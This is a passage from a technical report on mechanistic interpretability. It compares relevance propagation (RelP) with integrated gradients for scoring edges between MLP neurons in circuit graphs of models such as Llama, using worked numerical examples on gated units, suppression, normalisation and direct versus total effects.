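where c_n is the coefficient of node n for the metric, computed on the original input x, and x′ is the counterfactual. Arora and colleagues reverse the sign of the difference, and when they have no counterfactual they use n(x) alone, which amounts to a zero baseline. They state that they developed the method concurrently and kept the name RelP for simplicity. They also claim to be the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and to compute weights between them. LRP between pairs of neurons is older, as the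 2019 paper on attention heads shows, but that paper did not have the rules above.

The corresponding edge weight is

w(s→t) = h_s(x) · ∂h_t/∂h_s, with the derivative taken in the replacement model

The computation looks like this:

```
rmsnorm(r):    return scale * r / const(sqrt(mean(r^2) + eps))

attention(x):  A = const(softmax(scores(x)))
               return W_out (A V(x))            # for each head

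mlp(x):        G = W_gate x;   U = W_up x
               p = G * const(sigmoid(G)) * U    # SiLU, then product
               h = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * const(p)     # half rule
               save h;   return W_down h

run the model forward on x
for each target t:
    c = backward(from h_t)                      # one pass
    for each earlier source s:
        weight[s -> t] = h_s * c[h_s]
```

As written, the weight includes the effects along every path from the source neuron to the target neuron. Arora and colleagues also compute a direct version by blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between.

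For the direct route between two neurons at the same token position, the derivative has a simple form. Let G and U be the target's gate and up values, and let δG = h_s(g_t·d_s)/ρ and δU = h_s(u_t·d_s)/ρ be the amounts that the source supplies to each. Working through the rules gives

w(s→t) = h_t · ½ (δG/G + δU/U)

The weight is the target's activation times the average of two fractions, the source's share of the gate and its share of the up value. Suppose the gate is G = 2 and the up value is U = 4, so the target's activation is h_t = 7.05. A source that contributes δG = 1 to the gate and δU = 0 to the up value has shares of 1/2 and 0, which average to 1/4, so its weight is 1.76. The weight for a source at an earlier position is computed the same way, except that δG and δU also include the attention pattern entry and the value and output matrices of each head that carries the contribution.

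### Why the weights add up

Arora and colleagues prove that these attributions conserve the target's value. Normalisation and attention are linear when their factors are held constant. For a linear function without a constant term, the inputs times their gradients add up to the output, as with the linear unit above.

The gated MLP is different because it remains a product. With s for the constant σ(G), one neuron in the replacement model computes

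h(x) = s · (g·x) · (u·x)

where g and u are its input weights. Multiplying x by α multiplies both brackets by α, so h(αx) = α² h(x), which makes h a homogeneous function of degree 2. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

Σ_i x_i ∂h/∂x_i = 2h(x)

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions of degree 2, so without the half rule the attributions add up to twice the activation. The half rule halves every derivative on the left, and the sum becomes h(x).

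For example, let the two inputs be x = (1, 2), with g = (1, 1) and u = (2, −½). Then G = 3, U = 1, s = σ(3) = 0.953 and h = 2.86. The derivatives are s(U·1 + G·2) = 6.67 for the first input and s(U·1 − G·½) = −0.476 for the second. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 6.67 and −0.95, which sum to 5.72, or 2h. Halving these products gives 3.33 and −0.48, which sum to h, or 2.86.

Without the half rule, a contribution doubles at each gated MLP it crosses, so one that crosses ten is multiplied by 1,024. Long routes through the network would dominate short ones because the factor of two would not apply equally to every route.

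The proof implies that blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between makes everything that reaches the target a linear function of the token embeddings and the earlier MLP neurons. The direct weights of all those neurons and the weights of the embeddings therefore add up to exactly h_t. Integrated gradients can divide up the change in h_t along its path, but RelP divides up h_t itself, without numerical integration.

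### Where the proof stops

The argument assumes that no linear step has a bias, a constant the layer adds regardless of its input. If y = 3x + 2 and x = 1, the input receives 3 of the 5 and the bias receives the other 2. A bias b in a target's gate would receive a fraction b/(2G) of the target's activation. Bach and colleagues treated each bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, which restores the total but assigns part of it to something that carries no information about the input. Ali and colleagues still found small breaks in conservation under their rules and suspected that biases caused them. The MLPs in Llama have no biases, so the proof fits them well, but GPT-2 has biases throughout.

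Paired inputs are a bigger problem. The proof concerns an activation multiplied by a coefficient measured on the same input. In the paired form of RelP, the coefficient comes from x but multiplies the difference in activation between x and x′. The attributions then may not sum to the change in the target, because the quantities that RelP holds constant would be different on x′.

The earlier target has a gate of −6 on the actual input and 2 on the counterfactual, with an up value of 1. Switching to the counterfactual gate raises the target's activation by 1.78. Relevance propagation predicts a rise of 0.01 with coefficients from the actual input and 3.5 with coefficients from the counterfactual. Both predictions are better than the ordinary gradient's −0.10 and 8.7, but neither is close.

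The half rule prevents long routes from counting too much against a zero baseline, but it underestimates their effect when the counterfactual is close to the actual input. Suppose that both factors of a product are 11 on the actual input and 10 on the counterfactual. The product differs by 121 − 100 = 21. The ordinary gradient gives 11 + 11 = 22, and the half rule gives 11. The ordinary gradient is nearly right for small differences, so halving it loses half of the effect at each gated MLP along the route.

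Conservation cannot explain the good results that both RelP papers report on paired inputs. Errors of scale have little effect on a correlation or a ranking if they affect most nodes alike. Arora and colleagues define their edge weights with a zero baseline, so the limit on conservation mainly affects their paired node scores.

### What a constant attention pattern hides

The main objection to the replacement model is that it treats attention patterns as constant. A source neuron can influence a target by changing where a head attends, but this influence gets a weight of zero.

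In a simple example, an attention head reads from two positions with values 1 and 0. A source neuron at the current position adds to the query and shifts the attention pattern from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), which raises the head's output from 0.5 to 0.9. Ablating the source would lower the output by 0.4, but RelP assigns the whole 0.9 to the first position's value and nothing to the source. In the question about Dallas, a neuron that caused a head to attend to "Dallas" would likewise receive no credit, through the query, for the information the head read there.

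Checking conservation does not reveal the omission, since the attributions still add up to 0.9. Arora and colleagues say that conservation gives RelP sensitivity (a), as it does for integrated gradients. This is true with an all-zero baseline and no biases, but it can fail with a counterfactual baseline, because the omission would give the query zero attribution even if the query were the only thing that differed.

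Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their attention rule gives the queries no relevance. They defend it by noting that Arras and colleagues had justified treating gates in LSTMs the same way, and by citing their own results. In one test, they blanked out every word in a sentence, restored the words in order of relevance, and scored how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class rose. On movie-review sentences from SST-2, activation times gradient scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On longer reviews from IMDB, the attention rule alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. These results strongly support treating normalisation as constant, but their support for treating attention as constant is fairly weak.

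Achtibat and colleagues propagate relevance through the attention pattern instead of treating it as constant. As with any other product, they divide the relevance of pattern times value equally between the two factors. In the example, 0.45 would go to the first position's value and 0.45 to its entry in the pattern. A further rule for the softmax then carries the pattern's share back to the queries and keys. They report that their method, AttnLRP, was more faithful than the alternatives they tested, including the method of Ali and colleagues. Their tests replaced input tokens, so the results don't show whether propagating relevance through the pattern would also improve weights between neurons.

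The two RelP papers also differ on this point. Arora and colleagues hold the attention pattern constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the constant-attention rule among those available for transformers, but used no special rule for attention in their experiments, so gradients could flow through the softmax as usual. The close agreement they found with activation patching is therefore not evidence for holding the pattern constant, and the objection does not apply to the version they tested.

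Arora and colleagues answer that the replacement model changes only the backward pass, and that they run their final evaluations on the original model. They use RelP to choose which neurons or edges to keep, then ablate the rest in the original model, where attention responds to the ablation. If holding the attention pattern constant had caused RelP to miss neurons that the task needed, ablating those neurons should have lowered the circuit's faithfulness.

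This is a good answer for a circuit as a whole, but it doesn't validate the weight of each edge. The test may also be least sensitive to the neurons in question. In the subject–verb task, every prompt in a set follows one template that puts the subject at the same position. A neuron that directs attention to that position may have almost the same activation on every prompt. Mean ablation would then hardly change its activation, and the circuit would score well without it. Prompts that put the relevant word in different places would be a harder test.

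### Choosing the rules

Applying integrated gradients to a new model requires only the model's gradients. RelP also requires a rule for each kind of operation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this model-specific work among its limitations. For example, they used the half rule for Qwen2 and Gemma 2 but not for GPT-2 or Pythia, which have no multiplicative gates. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many MLPs, are also difficult because the router combines several of the operations that standard LRP rules handle badly.

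The work of writing the rules seems to me the lesser problem.

 Conservation leaves the choice of rules open, and different choices give different weights. In a gated MLP one could hold the entire gate constant, as Ali and colleagues do with the attention pattern, and pass all the relevance to the up value. The neuron would then be linear in its input, and the attributions would add up to h_t without any half rule. The direct weight would be

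w(s→t) = h_t · δU/U

The source that supplied half of the target's gate and none of its up value had a weight of 1.76 under the half rule, but its weight here is zero. Both rules conserve the target's activation, so conservation is no reason to prefer either one. A reason could be the symmetry between factors that the Shapley argument assumes, or the results of experiments on the original model.

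*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to make relevance propagation independent of model architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to the elementary operations that an automatic differentiation library records during the forward pass, then propagates relevance backward through that record. A new architecture would need no new code if all its operations already had rules. Someone still has to choose how each operation divides relevance among its inputs, and for a product of two signals the choice is the same in an attention head as in a gated MLP.

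## Where the two weights differ on the same pair of neurons

When a target responds linearly to its source, integrated gradients (IG) and RelP give the same weight. When the target is gated, the weights can differ by a factor of eight. The numerical examples below were calculated for this report and use a zero baseline unless stated otherwise. In "single-source IG", only the source changes along the path, so the exact weight is how much the target falls when the source is ablated to zero.

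### Where they agree

Suppose a target computes h = 3s₁ − 2s₂, with s₁ = 2. The slope with respect to s₁ is 3 everywhere, so IG gives 2 × 3 = 6. RelP has nothing to hold constant, so it also gives 6. Removing s₁ lowers the target by the same amount. Arora and colleagues note the same equality for linear functions in general.

The two methods also agree on SiLU with a single input z. IG gives SiLU(z) − SiLU(0), which is SiLU(z) because SiLU(0) = 0. RelP treats σ(z) as a constant and multiplies it by z, which also gives SiLU(z). At z = 1 both give 0.73, while z times the ordinary gradient gives 0.93. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), a paper on explaining image models, shows that z times the ordinary gradient differs from SiLU(z) by a factor of 1 + z − SiLU(z).

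For a product p = g·u, integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline increases both factors from zero together. At a fraction α of the path, the slope of p with respect to g is αu. This slope averages u/2 over the path, so g gets gu/2, and by the same reasoning so does u. The half rule gives the same split. Mehri and colleagues prove that splitting the gradient into any fractions a and b with a + b = 1 would also conserve the product, so IG gives a reason to choose one half, which conservation alone does not.

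That reason holds only for a zero baseline. In the earlier example, where both factors go from 10 to 11, IG gives each factor 10.5, while the half rule gives each only 5.5.

A gated neuron multiplies the SiLU of its gate by an up value, and for this neuron IG and RelP agree only approximately. With a gate of 2 and an up value of 1, the activation is 1.76. IG, with both inputs growing from zero, gives 0.98 to the gate and 0.78 to the up value, while RelP gives 0.88 to each. IG gives the gate more because SiLU gets steeper along the path, so it is steepest when the up value is already large. With a gate of −2 and the same up value, the activation is −0.24. IG then gives −0.02 to the gate and −0.22 to the up value, while RelP gives −0.12 to each.

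### One gated target, switched on and switched off

Now let the source supply only part of the gate. The target is

h = SiLU(g₀ + a·s) · u

where g₀ is what the rest of the network supplies to the gate. Take s = 2 and u = 1, and assume the source has no effect on u. In case A, g₀ = −2 and a = 2, so the source raises the gate from −2 to 2 and switches the target on. In case B, g₀ = 2 and a = −2, so the source lowers the gate from 2 to −2 and switches the target off.

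| | Case A: source switches target on | Case B: source switches target off |
|---|---|---|
| Target without the source | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| Target with the source | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| Effect of removal (exact single-source IG) | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Single-source IG, 10 steps | 2.24 | −1.76 |
| RelP | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| Activation times ordinary gradient | 4.36 | +0.36 |

The source's contribution to the gate is a·s, which is 4 in case A and −4 in case B. The ordinary slope of SiLU is 1.091 at a gate of 2 and −0.091 at a gate of −2. Multiplying gives 4.36 and +0.36, and the second has the wrong sign because SiLU dips slightly below zero before it flattens out. RelP replaces the slope by σ(G), where G is the whole gate, and the half rule halves the result:

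RelP weight = ½ · a·s · σ(G) · u

This is ½ × 4 × 0.881 = 1.76 in case A and ½ × (−4) × 0.119 = −0.24 in case B.

The ten-step figures are off because the usual formulas take the gradient at the right-hand end of each interval, which leaves out the starting point and counts the end point in full. With 100 steps, the result for case A is 2.02. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval gives exactly 2.00 and −2.00 even with ten steps, but only because SiLU's slopes at z and −z always add up to 1 and this path is symmetric about zero. Midpoints should still help on other paths. Reducing this error therefore takes little compute, unlike reducing the gap between −2.00 and −0.24.

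RelP comes so close to the removal effect in case A partly by luck. The source contributes 4 to a gate that totals 2, so its share of the gate is 200%, which the half rule cuts to 100% of the target, or 1.76. The rest of the gate gets −0.88 and the up value gets 0.88, so the three weights still sum to 1.76. In a neuron with the same activation function but no up value, the half rule would not apply, and the source would get 3.52.

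### Removal and share

The weights differ because single-source IG measures what would change if the source were removed, whereas RelP measures what share of the target's present value came through the source. Ali and colleagues likewise explain conservation as each input contributing a share of the score at the output.

A source's removal effect and its share can differ even when nothing saturates. Suppose the target is the product of g and u, and each of two sources supplies half of g and half of u. Removing either source halves both factors, so the product falls to a quarter of its value. Each source's removal effect is therefore ¾ of the target, while its share is ½. The two removal effects add up to 1½ times the target.

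The gap in case B can arise without RelP's use of constants, because IG can produce it too. If everything that feeds the target (the source, g₀ and u) grows from zero together, IG gives the source 1.96 in case A and −0.04 in case B. In case B this is further from the removal effect than RelP's −0.24. Whether a weight measures removal or share depends mainly on what else changes along the path. An IG weight computed by changing a whole layer at once is a kind of share, and some papers seem to use such weights, judging by the amount of compute reported.

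*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result behind this, a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024). The theorem shows that an attribution method that satisfies both conservation and linearity can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves when its input changes slightly. IG over a whole layer satisfies both conditions. The theorem does not apply to the single-source weight, because its weights do not have to add up as conservation requires.

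The effect of removing a source depends on the value that replaces it. In case A, replacing s = 2 with 1 instead of 0 brings the gate to 0 and makes the effect 1.76 instead of 2.00. If the source is 2 on every input in the dataset, mean ablation leaves it unchanged and its effect is zero, while RelP still gives it 1.76. The choice of replacement matters a good deal for whole circuits. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that different counterfactual designs for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits.

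A RelP weight is also a "share" only in a loose sense, because it can be much larger than the target's value. Suppose one source adds 10 to a gate and another subtracts 9.9, with nothing else present and an up value of 1. The gate is 0.1 and the target is 0.05, but the RelP weights are about 2.6 and −2.6, each some fifty times the target's size. They still add up to the target's value once the up value's part is included, but a graph that showed only the larger edges would make the target look very active.

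### Suppressing neurons

Case B is an example of suppression, where a source matters because it keeps its target's activation low. RelP handles this badly, and does worse as the suppression gets stronger. In the next table, the gate would be 2 without the source, and the up value is 1.

| Source's contribution to the gate | Target | Effect of removal | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | −1.03 | −0.37 |
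| −2 | 0.00 | −1.76 | −0.50 |
| −4 | −0.24 | −2.00 | −0.24 |
| −8 | −0.01 | −1.78 | −0.01 |

Once the target is firmly off, making the source stronger shrinks its RelP weight towards zero, because σ(G) falls faster than the contribution grows. The removal effect settles near −1.76, the activity that the source prevents. Dividing by the target's activation, as traced graphs do, gives exactly 1 in both case A and case B, so it would not help a reader distinguish suppression from activation.

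In RelP's defense, there seems to be almost nothing to explain about a target neuron near zero when the question is where the output came from. The neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and a node score with a zero baseline would seldom select it, whichever method computes the score. This defense doesn't extend to why the model didn't produce some other output, since the answer may lie in neurons that the model kept near zero.

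The problem is harder to notice when node scores and edge weights use different baselines. If the node scores come from paired inputs, a target that is active on the counterfactual input and suppressed on the actual one can get a large score and enter the graph. If the edge weights use a zero baseline, the neuron that suppressed the target gets a weight near zero, so the graph includes the target but doesn't show what suppressed it.

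### Redundant sources

Removing one source at a time can miss a dependence when another source acts as a backup. In the earlier example of min(1, s₁ + s₂), removing either source alone had no effect, although the target depended completely on the two together. Redundant suppressors are a harder case because both weights fail on them.

Suppose that a gate would be 2 on its own, and that two sources each subtract 6, which brings it to −10. Removing either source raises the gate only to −4, and the target goes from −0.0005 to −0.07. Each source then has a removal effect of +0.07, which wrongly suggests that it raises the target a little. The RelP weight of each is −0.0001. But removing both sources raises the target to 1.76. IG accounts for this by giving each source −0.88, provided that it moves the two together and holds everything else fixed. It is difficult to know which sources to group.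 Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that when components do not combine linearly, a complete causal account requires an intervention on every subset, or 2ⁿ forward passes for n components.

Trained networks do contain backups. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reviews evidence that redundancy can make ablating single units uninformative, and that in transformers the remaining components compensate for an ablated one, so the damage understates what that component was doing. Part of this evidence comes from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token. The second is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced by outputs from other prompts, which includes whatever later layers do in response. An edge weight has the same problem when the source can also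 reach the target through other neurons, which may respond to the removal and partly restore the target.

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas may be an example. Arora and colleagues used RelP to select neurons for that circuit, sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, and multiplied each group's activations by factors between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, they found a factor that changed the model's top prediction. No factor they tried did so for the sixth group, six neurons associated with the word "state", even though RelP had attributed enough of the output to each of them to pass its threshold. Other neurons may have carried the same information, which would explain this result. The change could also have lowered the probability of "Austin" without putting another word ahead of it.

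### Normalisation

A target reads the residual stream after normalisation, which creates redundancy even when the target itself is linear. For simplicity, suppose that normalisation divides the stream by its length. Suppose also that two neurons each write 10 units in the direction the target reads, and that the rest of the stream adds up to 5 units at right angles to that direction. The stream's length is √(20² + 5²) = 20.6, so the target reads 20/20.6 = 0.970.

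Removing either neuron shrinks the length along with the signal, so the reading falls only from 0.970 to 10/√(10² + 5²) = 0.894. The removal effect of each neuron is therefore 0.076, even though the two together supply the entire signal. RelP holds the length constant and gives each neuron 10/20.6 = 0.485.

The rest of the stream shows the opposite problem. It adds nothing in the target's direction, but removing it would raise the reading from 0.970 to 1, so its removal effect is −0.030. This influence is causal, but it acts only through the size of the stream. *Beyond receptive fields* describes a related confound in models that label each item in a sequence. When their normalisation pools statistics along the sequence, ablating a component also removes a shared path between positions, and the measured effect combines the two losses. In those models, ablation and retraining without the component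 gave results that differed by roughly a factor of ten. RMSNorm in Llama pools only over the coordinates at one position, so it does not spread the influence between positions.

For IG to divide up the target's whole value, as RelP does, the obvious choice is a path that scales the entire stream down to zero. But normalisation undoes the scaling until the stream is so small that the constant ε under the square root matters. If ε is a millionth of the stream's original squared length, the normalised vector still has 99.995% of its full size when the stream has shrunk to a tenth of its original length, and half of the vector's total change in size happens in the last 0.06% of the path.

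| | Each of the two neurons | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | 0.076 | −0.030 | 0.12 |
| RelP | 0.485 | 0 | 0.970 |
| IG on the whole stream, 10 steps | 0.084 | −0.167 | 0.000 |
| IG on the whole stream, exact | 0.673 | −0.377 | 0.970 |

The IG weights add up to about 0.01% of the change in the target's value with ten steps, and about half of it with a thousand. With ten steps, the individual weights are not zero but cancel almost exactly, so they are not shares of the target's value. Mehri and colleagues prove more generally that, for LayerNorm with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the IG total approaches zero as ε does. The exact integral does not vanish, so their result concerns the approximation of IG, not its definition.

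Even the exact weights are odd, because they come partly from the tiny stretch near zero where ε matters, and so depend on its value. Making ε ten times larger would hardly change the model's forward pass, but it lowers each neuron's weight from 0.67 to 0.64. I would therefore prefer RelP's constant length here even with unlimited compute, although the reasons for that rule are not settled either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says there is no good intuition yet for how to modify backpropagation across layer norms.

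Single-source IG avoids this problem because the rest of the stream keeps its size while one neuron shrinks. The problem partly affects IG-inputs with zero embeddings as the baseline. In the first block, normalisation cancels the shrinking of the embeddings, so the neurons there keep nearly their full activation until the end of the path. The input to later blocks changes gradually, because the first block adds an almost constant vector to a shrinking one. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies the residual stream and biases as what stops a transformer with LayerNorm from being invariant to the scale of its input. If the path runs between two real inputs, the stream does not normally pass near zero, and the problem mostly disappears.

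### Which question should an edge answer?

One argument for removal is that it measures what people usually mean by a causal edge. They take an arrow from a Dallas neuron to a Texas neuron to mean that the Texas neuron would behave differently without the Dallas neuron, and anyone can check this by running the original model with the Dallas neuron removed. The test doesn't require a rule for dividing a product or a decision to hold attention constant, so two researchers who use the same replacement value must get the same number. Removal also finds suppressors when they act alone, and it is the natural measure for someone who plans to edit the model.

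The argument for share is that a researcher tracing one output wants to know how the model produced it, including any route that had a backup. If two neurons both supplied "Texas", a graph that omitted both because either would have been enough would be a poor account. Shares can also be followed backward through several layers without counting the same value twice, because the shares entering each target add up to the value being divided, whereas separate removal effects cannot be combined this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives another reason to look beyond local change, which is that a constant function still contributes to the next layer.

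I think share is the better default for drawing the graph of a single output, and removal is the better test of a particular arrow. The two may also differ less in practice than in these examples. On a benchmark that scores attention heads and whole MLP blocks, Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that their method's rankings clustered with those from patching one component at a time and those from AttnLRP, the relevance method that also propagates through attention patterns. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with that cluster about MLP blocks, which is where gated neurons are, but not about attention heads. These methods ranked large components by their effect on the output, so the results may not carry over to edges between neurons.

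*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to generate hypotheses about which neurons matter for subject–verb agreement, then tests the candidates by intervening on them, with an IG calculation as a further check. This protects against including neurons that have a large share but no causal effect. It offers less protection against missing a suppressor, because intervening on the candidates cannot reveal one that was left out for having a RelP score near zero.

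## Direct effects, total effects and the weights shown in a traced graph

A source neuron often affects its target by several routes, some of which pass through other neurons. Whoever draws the graph must therefore decide whether an edge's weight should count all these routes or only those that bypass the other neurons in the graph.

### A chain of three neurons

In an example with no nonlinearities, three MLP neurons A, B and C are in successive blocks at one token position. A is 1. B is twice A, so B is 2. C is A plus three times B, so C is 1 + 6 = 7.

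If we set A to zero and let B respond, B falls from 2 to 0 and C falls from 7 to 0, so the total effect of A on C is 7. If we instead hold B at 2, C falls only to 6, so the direct effect is 1. The remaining 6 is the indirect effect through B.

Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. If B is twice A, and C is A minus three times B, the direct effect of A on C is 1, but the total effect is 1 − 6 = −5.

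A real model has far more routes. In the circuit that Arora and colleagues traced for the Dallas question, one neuron in the "Dallas" group is in layer 5 and one in the "Texas" group is in layer 21. A route between them can pass through the MLPs of any subset of the 15 layers in between. There are 32,768 such subsets, and each MLP has 14,336 neurons that a route could pass through.

"Direct" here excludes only routes through other MLP neurons. Attention heads between the source and the target still carry part of the direct effect.

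### Blocking the gradient

RelP gives the total effect unless one blocks some of the routes. In the chain, the derivative of C with respect to A is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Treating B as a constant in the backward pass removes the second term and leaves 1.

In a transformer, a stop-gradient on the intermediate MLPs has the same effect. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back through those MLPs. One way to do this is to place the stop-gradient at the input of every MLP before the target's. The gradient then reaches the neurons inside each MLP but goes no further back through them, so one backward pass from the target gives the direct weights of all earlier neurons.

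These direct weights and those of the token embeddings add up to the target's activation, as the conservation proof implied. They count each part of the activation once, under the last MLP neuron it passed through or, if it passed through none, under a token embedding. In the chain, 1 comes directly from A and 6 from B, for a total of 7.

The total weights are 7 for A and 6 for B. Their sum, 13, counts the 6 units that travel from A through B twice, once at A and once at B. In a deep model, a contribution that passes through ten MLPs would count ten times in a sum over all layers. Total weights within one layer count each contribution only once, since no route passes through two neurons of the same layer. Together with whatever bypasses that layer, they add up to the target's value.

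If the graph keeps every neuron, the direct weights also determine the total ones. Let D be the matrix of direct slopes, so that its entry for s and t is the derivative of h_t with respect to h_s with the intermediate MLPs blocked. By the chain rule, the matrix of total slopes is

T = D + D² + D³ + …

where D² covers the routes with one neuron in between, D³ those with two, and so on. The sum ends because every step leads to a later layer. This works for RelP because its slopes are constants on a given input. Removal effects in a nonlinear model do not multiply in this way.

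If B is pruned because it falls below the cutoff for inclusion, a graph with direct weights shows only an arrow of 1 from A to C, and most of C's value has no visible source. A total weight of 7 would still show C's dependence on A. Direct weights are therefore better when the graph keeps most of the neurons that matter, and total weights are better when the question is only about two distant neurons. Arora and colleagues tested both versions of RelP and used direct weights for their graphs.

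### What integrated gradients would have to hold fixed

Single-source IG measures how much the target falls as the source goes to zero. Everything after the source changes too, so this is a total effect. Measuring a direct effect requires holding the outputs of the intermediate MLPs at their values on the original input while the source changes.

A stop-gradient alone would not isolate the direct effect, because IG also changes activations in the forward pass. Suppose that B copies A, C is the product of A and B, and all three are 1. If we hold B at 1, removing A takes C from 1 to 0, so the direct effect is 1. If we let B follow A and only block its gradient, the slope of C with respect to A is α at a fraction α of the path. The slope averages ½ over the path, so the weight is ½. RelP would also give ½, because of the half rule. Without the clamp, IG therefore measures a share of the joint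 change instead of the direct effect of removal.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* applies such a clamp to an attention head. The paper measures how intervening on a neuron affects subject–verb agreement, then repeats the intervention while holding the value that one head reads from that position at its original level. Any effect that disappears the second time must have travelled through that head. In the model Pythia-1B, this showed that some neurons stayed relevant throughout training but came to act through a different head.

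Attention patterns and normalisation factors raise a further choice. A true direct removal effect would let them respond, since they are part of the direct route. Holding them fixed as well makes IG comparable with RelP, because the only nonlinearity left is inside the target. The exact weight then has a simple form. With G and U for the target's gate and up values, and δG and δU for what the source supplies to each by the direct route,

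w(s→t) = SiLU(G)·U − SiLU(G − δG)·(U − δU)

For the earlier source that supplied half of a gate value of 2, with an up value of 4, this gives a weight of 7.05 − 2.92 = 4.12, compared with a RelP weight of 1.76. The calculation requires no integration. One backward pass from G and one from U would give δG and δU for every source, so direct removal weights are hardly more complicated to compute than RelP weights.

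### Attribution flow

Raw edge weights are hard to compare because each is in units of its own target's activation. Suppose two edges both have a weight of 3. The first leads to a target with an activation of 6 that contributes 0.2 to the output logit, and the second leads to a target with an activation of 4 that contributes 2. The second edge matters far more to the answer.

To correct for this, Arora and colleagues take the fraction of the target that came from the source and multiply it by the target's own attribution to the output, R_t:

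flow(s→t) = (w(s→t) / h_t) · R_t

They call this the attribution flow. The two edges above have flows of 3/6 × 0.2 = 0.1 logits and 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 logits. Dividing each flow by the metric's value gives its share of the output.

Attribution flow also corrects the sign of the raw weight. Neurons in a gated MLP can have negative activations, and a negative activation can support the answer if the neuron's output vector points away from it. Suppose a target has an activation of −3 and an attribution of +1.5, and the edge from a source to that target has a raw weight of −2. The source makes the target more negative, which supports the answer, even though the raw weight looks like inhibition. The edge's flow is (−2/−3) × 1.5 = +1. Negative activations are common in practice. Of the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues list for the Dallas question, 13 carry a minus sign, which marks the neuron's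 negative side.

For RelP, the target's activation cancels out. R_t is h_t times the slope of the metric m with respect to h_t, so

flow(s→t) = h_s · (∂h_t/∂h_s) · (∂m/∂h_t)

with every slope taken in the replacement model. If the edges are direct, the flows into each neuron add up to R_t, and so do the flows out of it, counting the part that goes straight to the output. In the chain, with C itself as the output, 6 flows from A to B, 6 from B to C, and 1 from A to C. Flows in a common unit can also be added over a group of neurons, which raw weights cannot.

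### When the target is close to zero

The fraction w/h_t is easy to interpret when the target's value is clearly non-zero, but not when it is close to zero. In case B of the gated example, the source switches the target off. The target's activation is −0.24, and the removal effect of the source is −2.00, about 8.4 times as large. If each unit of the target adds one logit to the output, the target's own attribution is −0.24, but single-source IG gives the edge a flow of −2.00. The edge then carries about 840% of its target's attribution, so the fraction cannot be read as a share. RelP's weight equals the target's activation, so its flow is −0.24, which can be read as a share but does not show the suppression.

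The IG figure is the correct effect on the output only if the rest of the network is linear. For IG, R_t/h_t is the average slope of the output as the target goes from 0 to −0.24. Removing the source would take the target to 1.76, well outside that range.

If the source subtracts only 2 from the gate, the target is zero and the formula for flow divides by zero. Computing RelP's product of slopes without dividing avoids this problem. The flow is then −0.50, and the rest of the gate contributes +0.50, which cancels it.

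### How published graphs are built

Marks and colleagues are usually cited for graphs based on integrated gradients, but their edge scores use ordinary gradients. These scores have the same form as RelP's attribution flow, except that they use ordinary slopes instead of the replacement model's slopes and a counterfactual baseline instead of zero.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid the nonlinearity. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs from features, only about a hundred of which are active at each token position. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the slope of the target's preactivation (its value before the activation function). They compute that slope with gradients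 stopped at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators.

With all of these fixed, the target's preactivation is a linear function of the earlier features, the token embeddings and some error terms. The incoming edges add up to this preactivation without a half rule, and IG and RelP would give the same weights. Using preactivations also helps with suppression, because the source's effect does not shrink when the target switches off. In case B, that effect would be the −4 that the source adds to the gate. But the nodes in these graphs are active features, so a fully suppressed feature would still be missing. A gated MLP neuron has two preactivations, so the method does not carry over to it directly.

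| | Nodes | Edge score | Constant in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Mostly autoencoder features | Change in source × two ordinary gradients | Nothing |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features | Source activation × slope of target's preactivation | MLP outputs, attention patterns, normalisation |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Direct RelP weight, turned into a flow | Intermediate MLPs, attention patterns, normalisation, SiLU factor |

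The linear edges depend on a transcoder that only approximates the model. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make the activations exact, but these error nodes have no incoming edges, and the transcoder may still produce the activations by a different mechanism than the model does. They therefore perturb features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the same kind of direct effects for other models that have trained transcoders.

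Like RelP, the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do not measure how a token changes the attention pattern. The researchers gave a model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly contributed by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to.

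### Tracing the Dallas question

To trace the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues began Llama's reply with "Answer:" and used the sum of the model's five highest logits as the metric. They computed RelP scores with a zero baseline and kept neurons that scored at least 0.005 times the metric. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset and at many token positions.

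This left 257 neurons. If each accounts for at least 0.5% of the metric, their scores add up to at least 128%. The sum can exceed 100% because node scores are total effects, so the same value can count at several layers, and because neurons with negative scores can offset part of it.

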